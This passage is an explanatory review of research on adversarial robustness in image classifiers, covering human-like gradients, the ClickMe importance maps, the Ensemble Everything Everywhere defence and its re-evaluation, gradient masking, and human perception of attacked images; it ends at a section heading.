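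Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with σ = 0.5. The network had been trained on images with random noise, not attacked ones. They used PGD to raise the score of a chosen class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The L2 limit was 40, more than 13 times the usual ImageNet limit of 3.0. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would move every colour value by about 26/255.

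The altered images resembled the chosen class for both the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one, but not for an ordinary network. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on adversarial training. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports the same effect in another task, where networks label the separate regions of a picture.

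With light smoothing (σ = 0.25), the attack tended to scatter features of the new class across the picture, while with heavier smoothing (σ = 1) it tended to produce a single object. Kaur and colleagues also generated pictures from random starting images that had the typical colours and layout of the chosen class, which probably made the results look more like that class. A generated "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes, so the gradients captured the parts of an object better than its overall structure.

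All this evidence relies on researchers judging their own pictures. Kaur and colleagues reduced the risk of picking favourable examples by choosing many of the starting images and target classes at random, but they did not ask independent viewers to name what they saw. Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments "only exploratory". *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that claims about the human alignment of robust models are based mostly on visualisations.

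### Collecting human importance maps

Comparing attack locations with human judgements gives a number instead of an impression, but it requires a map of what people find important in each image. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected such maps through an online game called ClickMe:

1. The player sees an ImageNet photograph with the name of its class, and uses the mouse to paint over the parts that help most in recognising the object.
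2. After the player's first click, the game places a square "bubble" of 14 × 14 pixels wherever the cursor goes.
3. A neural network receives a version of the photograph that shows only the painted parts, with each bubble enlarged to 21 × 21 pixels, and tries to classify it.
4. The round ends when the right class is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. Players earn more points for faster rounds.

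The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, about 2.4 per image. Each image's combined map shows how often players painted each pixel.

Players might have learned to choose what helped the network instead of what helps people. The researchers checked this by comparing the maps with those from an earlier game in which both players were human, and found a strong correlation. To test whether the chosen parts were enough for people, they also gave 120 participants about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. Participants who saw the parts that ClickMe ranked highest reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the picture's pixels visible. Another group, shown the parts that attract attention when people look at a picture with no task in mind, reached its best accuracy only when the whole picture was visible.

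The maps are still noisy. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, repeatedly split the players into random halves and found an average correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps. A model's score can therefore be well below 1 and still be close to the agreement between people.

### Calculating adversarial alignment

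Adversarial alignment uses Spearman's rank correlation. The calculation ranks the places in an image from most to least important to people, ranks them again from most to least changed by a successful attack, and compares the two orders. With n places and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a place's two ranks. The table shows an invented example with four regions of a monkey picture. The real calculation uses individual pixels.

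| Region | Importance to people | Size of change | Rank by importance | Rank by change | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Body | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The values of d² add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. If the attack changed the sky most and the face least, with the others also in reverse order, ρ would be −1.

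Ranking discards useful information. If the attack had swapped the branch and the sky instead of the face and the body, the score would also be 0.8, although the face matters far more for recognising a monkey. The score would also stay the same if the attack altered the face a hundred times more than the branch.

### Tolerance and alignment in 283 models

In a 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues measured adversarial alignment and perturbation tolerance for 283 networks. Most were either convolutional networks or vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The test used 1,000 images, each from a different ImageNet class. For each image, they ran a three-step L2 PGD attack and looked for the smallest perturbation limit at which it succeeded. They used a binary search, trying a smaller limit after each success and a larger one after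 each failure.

More accurate networks tended to tolerate larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and tolerance. However, attacks on them matched the human maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. The most accurate network, a very large transformer called EVA, classified 89.57% of ordinary images correctly but had an alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to change the places that people consider less important. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38.

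Transformers generally tolerated larger changes, while convolutional networks had higher alignment. Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception to this trade-off, with high tolerance and moderate alignment, but they were much less accurate on ordinary images.

### The neural harmonizer

Linsley and colleagues also tested whether training on human maps could improve both measures. They used the neural harmonizer, a training method that Fel and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. It minimises

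λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ [z(Pᵢ(g))]⁺ − [z(Pᵢ(φ))]⁺ ‖₂ + classification loss + λ₂ · Σθ²

The parts of this formula work as follows:

- g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, and φ is the human importance map.
- Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the two maps have to match in both broad layout and finer detail.
- z rescales a map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A map with values 1, 2, 3 and 6 becomes approximately −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Multiplying the original values by ten would give the same result, so the overall size of the gradient doesn't matter.
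- The ⁺ sign replaces negative values with zero. Only 1.60 remains in the example, which restricts the comparison to the most important places.
- The classification loss rewards correct labels, as in ordinary training.
- The last term discourages large network weights θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the human maps and the weights count.

For images without a human map, training omits the first term of the loss. Fel and colleagues measured how well a model's gradients matched the human maps as a percentage of the agreement between people. For one vision transformer, the method raised this score from 28.7% to 72.6%, and the network also became about 4% more accurate.

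In the 2023 study, a harmonized ResNet-50 had an average perturbation tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. However, the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ordinary images. Attacks on harmonized networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture almost unchanged.

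These networks' high alignment is partly expected, because they were trained on maps from the same game as the test maps, though for different images. The gain in tolerance is more informative because the training did not use attacks, but it is also less certain because it depends on how good the test attack was.

### Weaknesses of the measure

Three-step PGD is a weak attack, so the tolerance figures are upper bounds, which may be looser for some networks than for others. Linsley and colleagues checked 100 of their networks on 100 images with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is slower and usually finds smaller changes. The two attacks' results correlated at 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment, so the choice of attack seems to affect the tolerance ranking more than the alignment results.

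The tolerance figures are also hard to compare across networks. The EVA model takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, while many others take 224 × 224. The same change to every pixel has an L2 norm 1.5 times greater in the larger image, so image size may account for part of the accurate networks' advantage. The unit is unclear too, because the stated search range is 0.001 to 10 but both ResNet-50 averages exceed 10.

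Another problem is that photographers usually put the main object in the middle. Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one map and used it as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested matched the human maps better than this fixed map did. Their test used gradients instead of attacks, but the same bias could affect adversarial alignment, because an attack that concentrated on the centre of every picture might score fairly well.

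Faint speckle on a monkey's face could score as highly as a change that turns the face into a dog's. Linsley and colleagues did not show the attacked images to viewers. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) similarly criticizes maps that explain a model's decisions for showing which parts of an image the model relies on but not what it detects there.

### Results on newer models

Later work supports the finding that the most accurate networks are not the most human-like. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared ClickMe maps with the smoothed gradients of a large collection of networks. This comparison needs no attack, so it avoids the problem of weak attacks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, accounting for about half of the variation in the human maps. Alignment fell steeply among networks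 more accurate than this one. The researchers attribute the fall to the networks' use of features such as background textures, which help with classification but which people don't use.

Adversarially trained networks did not lead in every comparison. The 2022 study by Fel and colleagues included 13 networks trained to resist noise or attacks, but DenseNet121 matched human judgements best, at 38% of the agreement between people. The two studies used different sets of networks and processed the gradients differently, so a network's rank may depend on how researchers turn its gradient into a map.

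The training objective also affects how closely networks match human judgements. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks both to classify images and to estimate how probable each image is. They varied the relative weight of the two goals but kept the architecture and data the same. Networks with intermediate weights matched the ClickMe maps better than those trained for only one goal, and they also matched people better in five other comparisons. The study measured which parts of the images the networks used as evidence, but did not measure where attacks changed the images.

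Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used a stronger attack but different measures of human likeness. They ran AutoAttack on 118 networks and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 benchmarks, which covered similarity to recordings from animals' brains, similarity to human behaviour, and engineering tests such as recognising distorted images. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest perturbation limit and had no significant relationship with robustness at larger limits. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that test whether a network classifies by shape or by texture.

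The largest perturbation limit in this study was 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet, because the researchers wanted a wide spread of scores. They had to exclude seven networks whose design imitates the early visual system, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suspect that gradient masking made these networks look more robust in earlier studies than they were.

### Why robust models have such gradients

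The most developed explanation comes from *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023). Srinivas and colleagues assume that natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. A small step along the surface gives another plausible image, such as one where a dog's ear is slightly longer, while a step off it adds something that natural images don't contain, such as speckle. They argue that robust models' gradients look meaningful because these models are more sensitive to steps along the surface than to steps off it.

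Suppose an image has only two values and natural images differ only in the first. If a model's gradient is (3, 4), the 3 lies along the surface of natural images and the 4 points off it, so the off-surface part makes up 4²/(3² + 4²) = 64% of the gradient's squared length. If we add the same amount of random noise to both values, the noise in the second value also causes 64% of the average squared change in the output. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two shares are always equal when the noise is very small. A model that barely responds to off-surface noise must therefore have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface.

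This does not yet explain why robust training makes models ignore off-surface changes, since most methods penalise sensitivity in every direction equally. The explanation is that the penalty competes with the need to classify correctly. One such method adds a multiple of the gradient's squared length to the loss, which splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖part along the surface‖² + λ‖part off the surface‖²

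In the example, training can reduce the 4 to 0 without affecting the classification of any natural image, because natural images never differ in that value. Reducing the 3 makes the model worse at telling the classes apart, so training removes the off-surface part first.

Ordinary training has no such pressure. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. Adversarial training leaves the gradients less free to change because its loss also depends on altered images nearby. But the gradients of a network's raw scores, the numbers it converts into probabilities, can still change. Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't affect the probabilities, but it changes the gradient of each score if the amount varies from image to image.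 Kaur and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues both used raw scores, so it would be worth repeating their comparisons with gradients of the loss.

### Objects and backgrounds

A gradient can lie along the surface of natural images and still highlight the wrong thing, such as the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore consider the best classifier that anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how images and labels arise. For class i, its gradient is

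∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇log p(x | j)

Each term on the right is the change that would make the image more typical of a class. If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes the same amount, d, to every term. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, so the background contributes d − d = 0 in total, and only the parts of the image that carry information about the class remain in the gradient.

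The condition often fails on real datasets. Srinivas and colleagues accept that datasets with many varied classes may have no background that is irrelevant to the class. If most photographs of a certain fish show it in an angler's hands, the hands help predict the class, and even the best classifier's gradient can highlight them. A ClickMe player would probably still paint the fish rather than the hands. Low adversarial alignment on ImageNet can therefore mean that a network has learned a real regularity in the dataset that people ignore.

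### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with several robust methods, including adversarial training and random noise. They estimated the surface of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into 128 numbers and rebuilds it. They then measured how much each classifier's output changed when they added noise along the surface or off it.

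To measure how natural the gradients looked, they used a diffusion model to calculate the score, which is the direction that makes an image more probable. They compared pictures of the score and the gradient using LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance. As they increased the strength of robust training, the networks passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Response to noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
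|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | At first more sensitive off the surface than along it | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Less sensitive off the surface than along it | Still high | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Insensitive in both directions | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

The pattern was consistent across the training methods, and gradient similarity also rose and then fell on a small-image version of ImageNet. In another test, the researchers placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit as a distraction. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, but the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

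The excessive regime resembles the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, where very robust networks gave the same prediction even after a digit's true label had changed. This regime also means that making a model more robust doesn't always make its gradients more human-like. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a model should not be more robust than the best possible classifier, and they criticise benchmarks that don't distinguish changes along the surface from changes off it.

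The evidence for the account is still indirect. The autoencoder gives only an approximate surface, and the score substitutes for the gradients of an ideal classifier, which nobody has. LPIPS is a network's estimate of how similar people would find two images, so this study too lacks human viewers. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces the effect. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still builds on the idea, using it to justify choosing adversarially trained networks for a method that explains a classifier's decision by showing how the image would have to differ for the decision to change.

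The account explains why robust models should have meaningful gradients. Some researchers have also reasoned from meaningful gradients to robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks to have gradients aligned with human perception as a defence. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposes that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

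## Do human-like gradients show that a defence is robust?

Following a perceptually aligned gradient adds recognisable features of a class to an image. Kaur and colleagues found such gradients in models made robust by two quite different methods, but it doesn't follow that a new defence with aligned gradients is robust. Suppose that 10 of 100 new defences are robust and that all 10 have aligned gradients. If 30 of the 90 fragile defences also have them, then 30 of the 40 defences with aligned gradients are fragile. Noise-like gradients would still show that a defence is fragile in this example, because all the robust ones have aligned gradients.

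Aligned gradients can also appear in models that are only slightly robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in networks trained against very small attacks. These networks were about as accurate on clean images as ordinary ones, but not highly robust. A tester therefore can't infer a model's robustness from meaningful-looking gradients.

### Training for aligned gradients

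The best evidence for the converse comes from Ganz and colleagues. Adversarial training produces robustness and aligned gradients together, so it can't show whether one leads to the other. Ganz and colleagues instead trained networks to have aligned gradients using only unaltered images. Their objective is

classification loss + λ · Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_c(x), g(x, c) ) ]

Here f_c is the network's score for class c, and g(x, c) is a target direction in which changing the image should make it look more like that class. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction. If the gradient is (3, 4), a target of (6, 8) gives a penalty of 0, and a perpendicular target of (4, −3) gives a penalty of 1.

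Nobody knows the ideal target directions, so the researchers tried four substitutes:

- One image: the direction from x to a fixed training image of class c.
- Class mean: the direction from x to the average of all training images of class c.
- Nearest neighbour: the direction from x to the most similar image in a sample from class c.
- Score-based: a direction from a diffusion model, which estimates how to make x more typical of class c and subtracts how to make x more probable as an image in general.

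By Bayes' rule, the score-based direction approximates the gradient of log p(c | x) that the best possible classifier would have. The researchers first checked by eye that large changes along the trained networks' gradients added features of the chosen class. They then ran AutoAttack. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, 0.5 | L∞ attack, 8/255 |
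|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned, one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned, class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned, nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned, score-based | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Alignment training made these networks substantially more robust without training them on any attacked images. It sometimes did better than adversarial training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the score-based network kept 43.53% accuracy under L∞ attacks at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for the L∞-trained network. Increasing λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. Adding the alignment penalty to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also raised L∞ robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78%.

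There is little sign that masked gradients explain these results. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and the score-based network's accuracy fell to 30.43% in L2 and 1.92% in L∞ when the perturbation limit doubled, as it should. An adaptive attack might still lower the network's accuracy further. Tramèr and colleagues report that AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that they broke completely with adaptive attacks.

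It is less clear that human-like gradients caused the robustness. Three of the targets have the form r − x, where r is an image or an average of images. This is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², so the penalty pushes the network towards scoring each class by how close the image is to r. Such a score changes smoothly as the image changes, which could make the network robust whether or not people find its gradients meaningful. The one-image target directs every picture towards the same photograph of a bird, a crude guide to what birds look like, yet it produced most of the L2 gain. Training towards directions that are equally smooth but meaningless to people would help separate the two explanations.

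The gain also depended on the architecture. A vision transformer trained on any of the three simpler targets reached at most 0.21% accuracy under L∞ attacks, while the score-based target gave 22.1%. Even if this kind of training reliably makes networks robust, a new defence may get meaningful gradients in some other way.

### How Ensemble Everything Everywhere works

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan based a defence on the converse, which they call the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis". Neither of the defence's two main parts requires adversarial training.

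The first part gives the network several versions of each image at once, loosely imitating the way human eyes keep moving. It shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, scales the copies back up and stacks them with the original. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour.

The second part combines predictions from different layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack made a network's final layer see a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still saw a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results with a method they call CrossMax. Suppose three classifiers give these scores, and an attacker has fooled the third:

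| Classifier | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 20 | 2 |

The average score is highest for "car", because one extreme score outweighs the rest. CrossMax prevents this in three steps:

1. It subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of that classifier's scores. The rows become 0, −3, −1; then 0, −2, −4; then −19, 0, −18.
2. It subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class. Only the "cat" column changes, to 0, −3, −17.
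3. It takes the median for each class, which gives 0 for "dog", −2 for "car" and −3 for "cat". The answer is "dog".

When the classifiers are layers of one network, CrossMax uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate.

The order of the steps matters. In a test with ten separately trained networks and attacks at 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in this order, 4% with neither, and 0% with the order reversed. The networks were the same each time, so the gain came entirely from how CrossMax combined their scores. The gain could mean that adversarial examples had become rarer, or only that the attack was less able to find them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran a similar comparison on the full defence and concluded that gradient masking was very unlikely.

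They tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. At 8/255, their best model without adversarial training scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these scores to 78% and 51%, when the leaderboard records were 73.71% and 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so sampling error alone could move them by about seven or eight points in either direction.

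After both attacks in the suite, the best CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training classified only 37.32% of images correctly. The headline figure of 48.16% appears to come from running the attacked images through the model again. The defence adds fresh noise each time, so an image that fools it once may not fool it again. The higher figure is reasonable for an attacker who gets one attempt, but not for one who can keep submitting the same image.

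### Why the attacks looked meaningful

The pictures seemed to support the high scores, because masked gradients should have produced noise rather than recognisable features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan followed the model's gradient for 400 steps and allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual limit. An attack meant to turn a pear into an apple drew an edge down the middle, so that the pear looked like two apples. Another made an elephant green and spikier, like a dinosaur.

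However, another experiment in the same paper produced recognisable pictures by attacking seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, although each classifier alone would be easy to fool with a tiny change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wrote the change to an image as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, and added random shifts and noise during the attack. The way the attacker builds the change can therefore determine whether it looks like an object or like noise.

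The defence may benefit from the same effect. A gradient that passes through the 4 × 4 copy tends to move whole blocks of pixels together, because each pixel of that copy stands for an 8 × 8 block of the original. This favours broad shapes over speckle, even if the model is still fragile.

### Planting adversarial examples to test an attack

A more direct way to check for gradient masking is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose such a check, which works like a unit test in software. For each test image, the tester does the following:

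1. Sample random altered images well inside the ε limit, and others exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the defence's network but replace its last layer with a new one, and train that layer to tell the two groups apart.
3. Skip the image if the new layer makes any mistakes. Otherwise, every sampled image at the limit is now an adversarial example, because the modified network labels it differently from the original.
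4. Run the attack from the defence's original evaluation and record whether it finds an image within the limit that changes the answer.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The tester also tries random changes, with about as many attempts as the attack. If random changes work nearly as well, the test is too easy to evaluate the attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it for eleven of them. One of the eleven was the defence from *Get fooled for the right reason* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2021). The original attack found a planted example 4% of the time, because a software error let parts of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, it found a planted example every time, and the defence's robust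 accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. One flawed evaluation passed because the attack itself was sound but the developers had used it incorrectly. It moved images away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified network always labels the image correctly before the attack. In the other false pass, the test was too easy, since random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

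Failing is more informative because it shows that the attack misses adversarial examples that certainly exist. The attack's failure to find any in the original model is therefore poor evidence of robustness, though this doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

### The re-evaluation and its bug

Jie Zhang and colleagues applied this unit test to Ensemble Everything Everywhere in a report they first published as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). The pass rate was 60%, far below the 95% threshold. They also plotted the loss for small changes to an image. The surface was covered in spikes, so the gradient at one point gave little indication of the loss a small step away. A smooth surface would have let an attack increase the loss steadily.

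On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues' corrected adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 14%, a drop similar to the one from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. These results are much better evidence that aligned gradients don't imply robustness than the paper they cite for that view, in which Ganz and colleagues argue the opposite.

The first version of the attack had reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains what went wrong in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. In Fort's reproduction, the total change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255, and one of his examples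 reached about 83/255, with obvious damage to the picture. Measuring the distance between each final image and the original would have caught the mistake.

Fort also ran his own attack within the correct limit, on a version of the defence that combines 54 layers. He considers this version much stronger than the demonstration model that Zhang and colleagues had attacked. He reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which is only an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it. He argues that this is meaningful robustness, but accepts that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to attacks within the limit.

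Fort's other reply is that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and that a sea was a mountain. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the same problem on CIFAR-10, where about 7% of all test images no longer matched their label after being attacked. Such label changes could explain some of the defence's errors, but they would have to affect about a third of the test images to explain the whole fall from 48% to 14%. Two pictures and a restricted choice of answers are not enough evidence for that.

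### How gradients can be meaningful but misleading

A spiky loss surface can still have an overall slope towards images that people recognise as the target class. An attack that changes the image enough will follow that slope. An attacker limited to a perturbation of 8/255 has to find a good direction over a short distance, where the spikes matter more.

This difference can be large. Suppose, for example, that the gradient for each pixel has a steady part of 1, which points towards the target class, and a random part that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10 and changes at every step. After one step, about 54% of pixels have moved in the right direction and 46% in the wrong one. If the pixels matter equally, the attacker gets about 8% of the effect that perfect directions would give.

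After 400 steps, the steady parts add up to 400, while the random parts have a standard deviation of 10 × √400 = 200. About 98% of pixels have moved in the right direction, and a clear picture of the target can emerge, provided the changes have room to accumulate. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel can move only four steps in one direction before it reaches the limit. The result then depends mostly on the last few steps, so the random part never averages out.

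Expectation over transformation (EoT) solves this by averaging gradients over random draws before each step. With 400 draws, about 98% of the directions are correct from the start. This takes 400 times as much computation per step, which may make a weak defence look strong to a tester who stops too early.

The spikes in Ensemble Everything Everywhere may come from CrossMax as well as from randomness. For each class, CrossMax uses the third-highest score among the layers, and a small change to the image can change which layer that score comes from. The gradient then jumps because it comes from a different part of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a game of cat and mouse for the attacker and intended it as a strength. It makes adversarial examples harder to find, but doesn't by itself remove them.

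### Earlier defences with partial robustness

*ME-Net* (2019) is a similar case. This defence randomly deletes pixels, then fills them in using matrix estimation, which reconstructs a grid of numbers from its overall pattern. The process was meant to preserve an object's shape while destroying the finer structure of an adversarial change. *ME-Net* reported strong results even against attacks designed to get around masked gradients.

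Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over ME-Net's random deletions and used an approximate gradient for the reconstruction step. This attack reduced one version of the defence to 13% accuracy and another to a similar level. They also attacked the underlying network separately and found that it had some robustness. Training on reconstructed images had apparently led it to learn slightly more robust features, as ME-Net's developers expected.

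Ensemble Everything Everywhere also kept some accuracy under the corrected attack, whereas an ordinary network's accuracy would normally fall to zero. Both defences may therefore have improved what the network learned, while their random processing made the improvement look much larger than it was. Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing a defence's parts separately to find out where the gain comes from.

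They have themselves treated meaningful gradients as supporting evidence of robustness. One of the thirteen defences they examined in 2020 rejected suspicious images using an adversarially trained detector for each class. Large changes that raised a detector's score produced recognisable pictures of its class. This was one reason they initially expected the defence to withstand attack, but a better attack reduced the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%.

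Tramèr and colleagues then cited the meaningful pictures again, as one of four reasons to believe that these lower figures were close to the truth. The other three were that the defence was simple, that the attack was simple, and that more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. This is consistent with their later warning about Ensemble Everything Everywhere, because adversarial training already gave them grounds to expect some robustness from the detectors, and the pictures added a little evidence. The pictures did not show that the original scores were up to 19 points too high.

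### Human likeness across 144 models

Models can resemble people in ways other than their gradients, and those might predict robustness better. The final version of the study by Hoak and colleagues compares 144 models on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that measure how closely models match biological vision. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under AutoAttack was explained by the models' average benchmark scores at three L∞ limits.

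| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% (not significant) |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% (not significant) |

At the smallest limit, the relationships are weaker than in the earlier version with 118 models, where engineering tests explained up to 27%. They also weaken as the attack gets stronger, although all three limits are well below the usual 4/255.

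Individual benchmarks, including those that set shape against texture, again predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest limit, the brain benchmark with the strongest positive correlation used recordings of responses to natural textures in V2, an early visual area. Benchmarks based on fMRI scans tended to have the most negative correlations. Whether a more brain-like model appears more robust therefore depends on which brain measurements the tester chooses.

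The best predictors need confirmation on new models. The study covered 105 benchmarks and three limits, which gives 315 correlations. About 16 would pass a 5% significance test by chance if no benchmark were related to robustness. Even the strongest correlations are probably moderate, because the colour scale on the chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation.

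Hoak and colleagues also plotted the models so that those with similar benchmark scores appeared close together. The robust models formed a tight group, while the fragile ones were widely scattered. They conclude that there are many ways to be fragile but that robustness goes with a particular profile of human likeness. The robust models may instead be close together because they share a training method. The sample includes adversarially trained networks, and if these make up most of the group, their profile may be a result of that training and not a reason for their robustness.

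The sample also leaves out models known or suspected to mask their gradients, for which a tester would most need to know whether the defence is robust. Of the 240 models, the researchers removed 89 because they didn't fit ImageNet or because gradient masking prevented the robustness test from running. They also left out the seven vision-inspired VOne networks because they suspect that gradient masking affected those models' earlier robustness results. A benchmark that predicts robustness among the remaining 144 models may therefore fail on a new brain-inspired defence that masks its gradients.

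## Do robust classifiers categorise images as people do?

Average benchmark scores don't show which images a model and a person would label differently, so researchers have used networks to make images and asked people what they see in them. People and networks share some sensitivities, and robust networks share more of them with people than ordinary networks do. But when researchers search for images on which robust networks and people disagree, they find many.

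### Small attacks also bias people

People normally give an attacked image its original label, but the attack can still influence them slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, measured this influence by making two attacked versions of the same photograph. For example, they might alter one copy of an omelette picture to make a group of networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other to make them more likely to classify it as a truck. Participants saw both versions, with no time limit, and chose the more cat-like one or, in other rounds, the more truck-like one. Both pictures show the same omelette, so its own resemblance to a cat or truck can't explain their choices. A preference for cleaner images can't explain them either, because the right choice depends on the question.

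About 390 people took part. When the attack changed each colour value by at most 2/255, participants made the choice the networks predicted on 52% of trials, a small but reliable difference from the 50% expected from guessing. Over changes from 2/255 to 16/255, the average bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points. A network not used to make the images made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials at 2/255.

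When participants labelled single images, they made relatively few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255. The correct labels had therefore not changed, so a classifier that changes its answer is still wrong. The bias is also poor evidence that a model is robust, because the network in the comparison had the same bias and was far more easily influenced by the perturbations.

Earlier work suggested a closer match. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people fooling images, patterns that a network confidently labels as an object although they show none. When 200 people guessed which of two labels a network had given each pattern, they were right 74% of the time. In another experiment, participants answered "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels, and 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

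Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed data from a high-profile study of this kind and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and classifiers than the study had reported, and how much they agreed depended on the images and the design of the experiment. For some well-known methods of making fooling images, they found no agreement. A developer could therefore make a model look more human-like by choosing favourable images.

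### Attacks on robust networks change what people see

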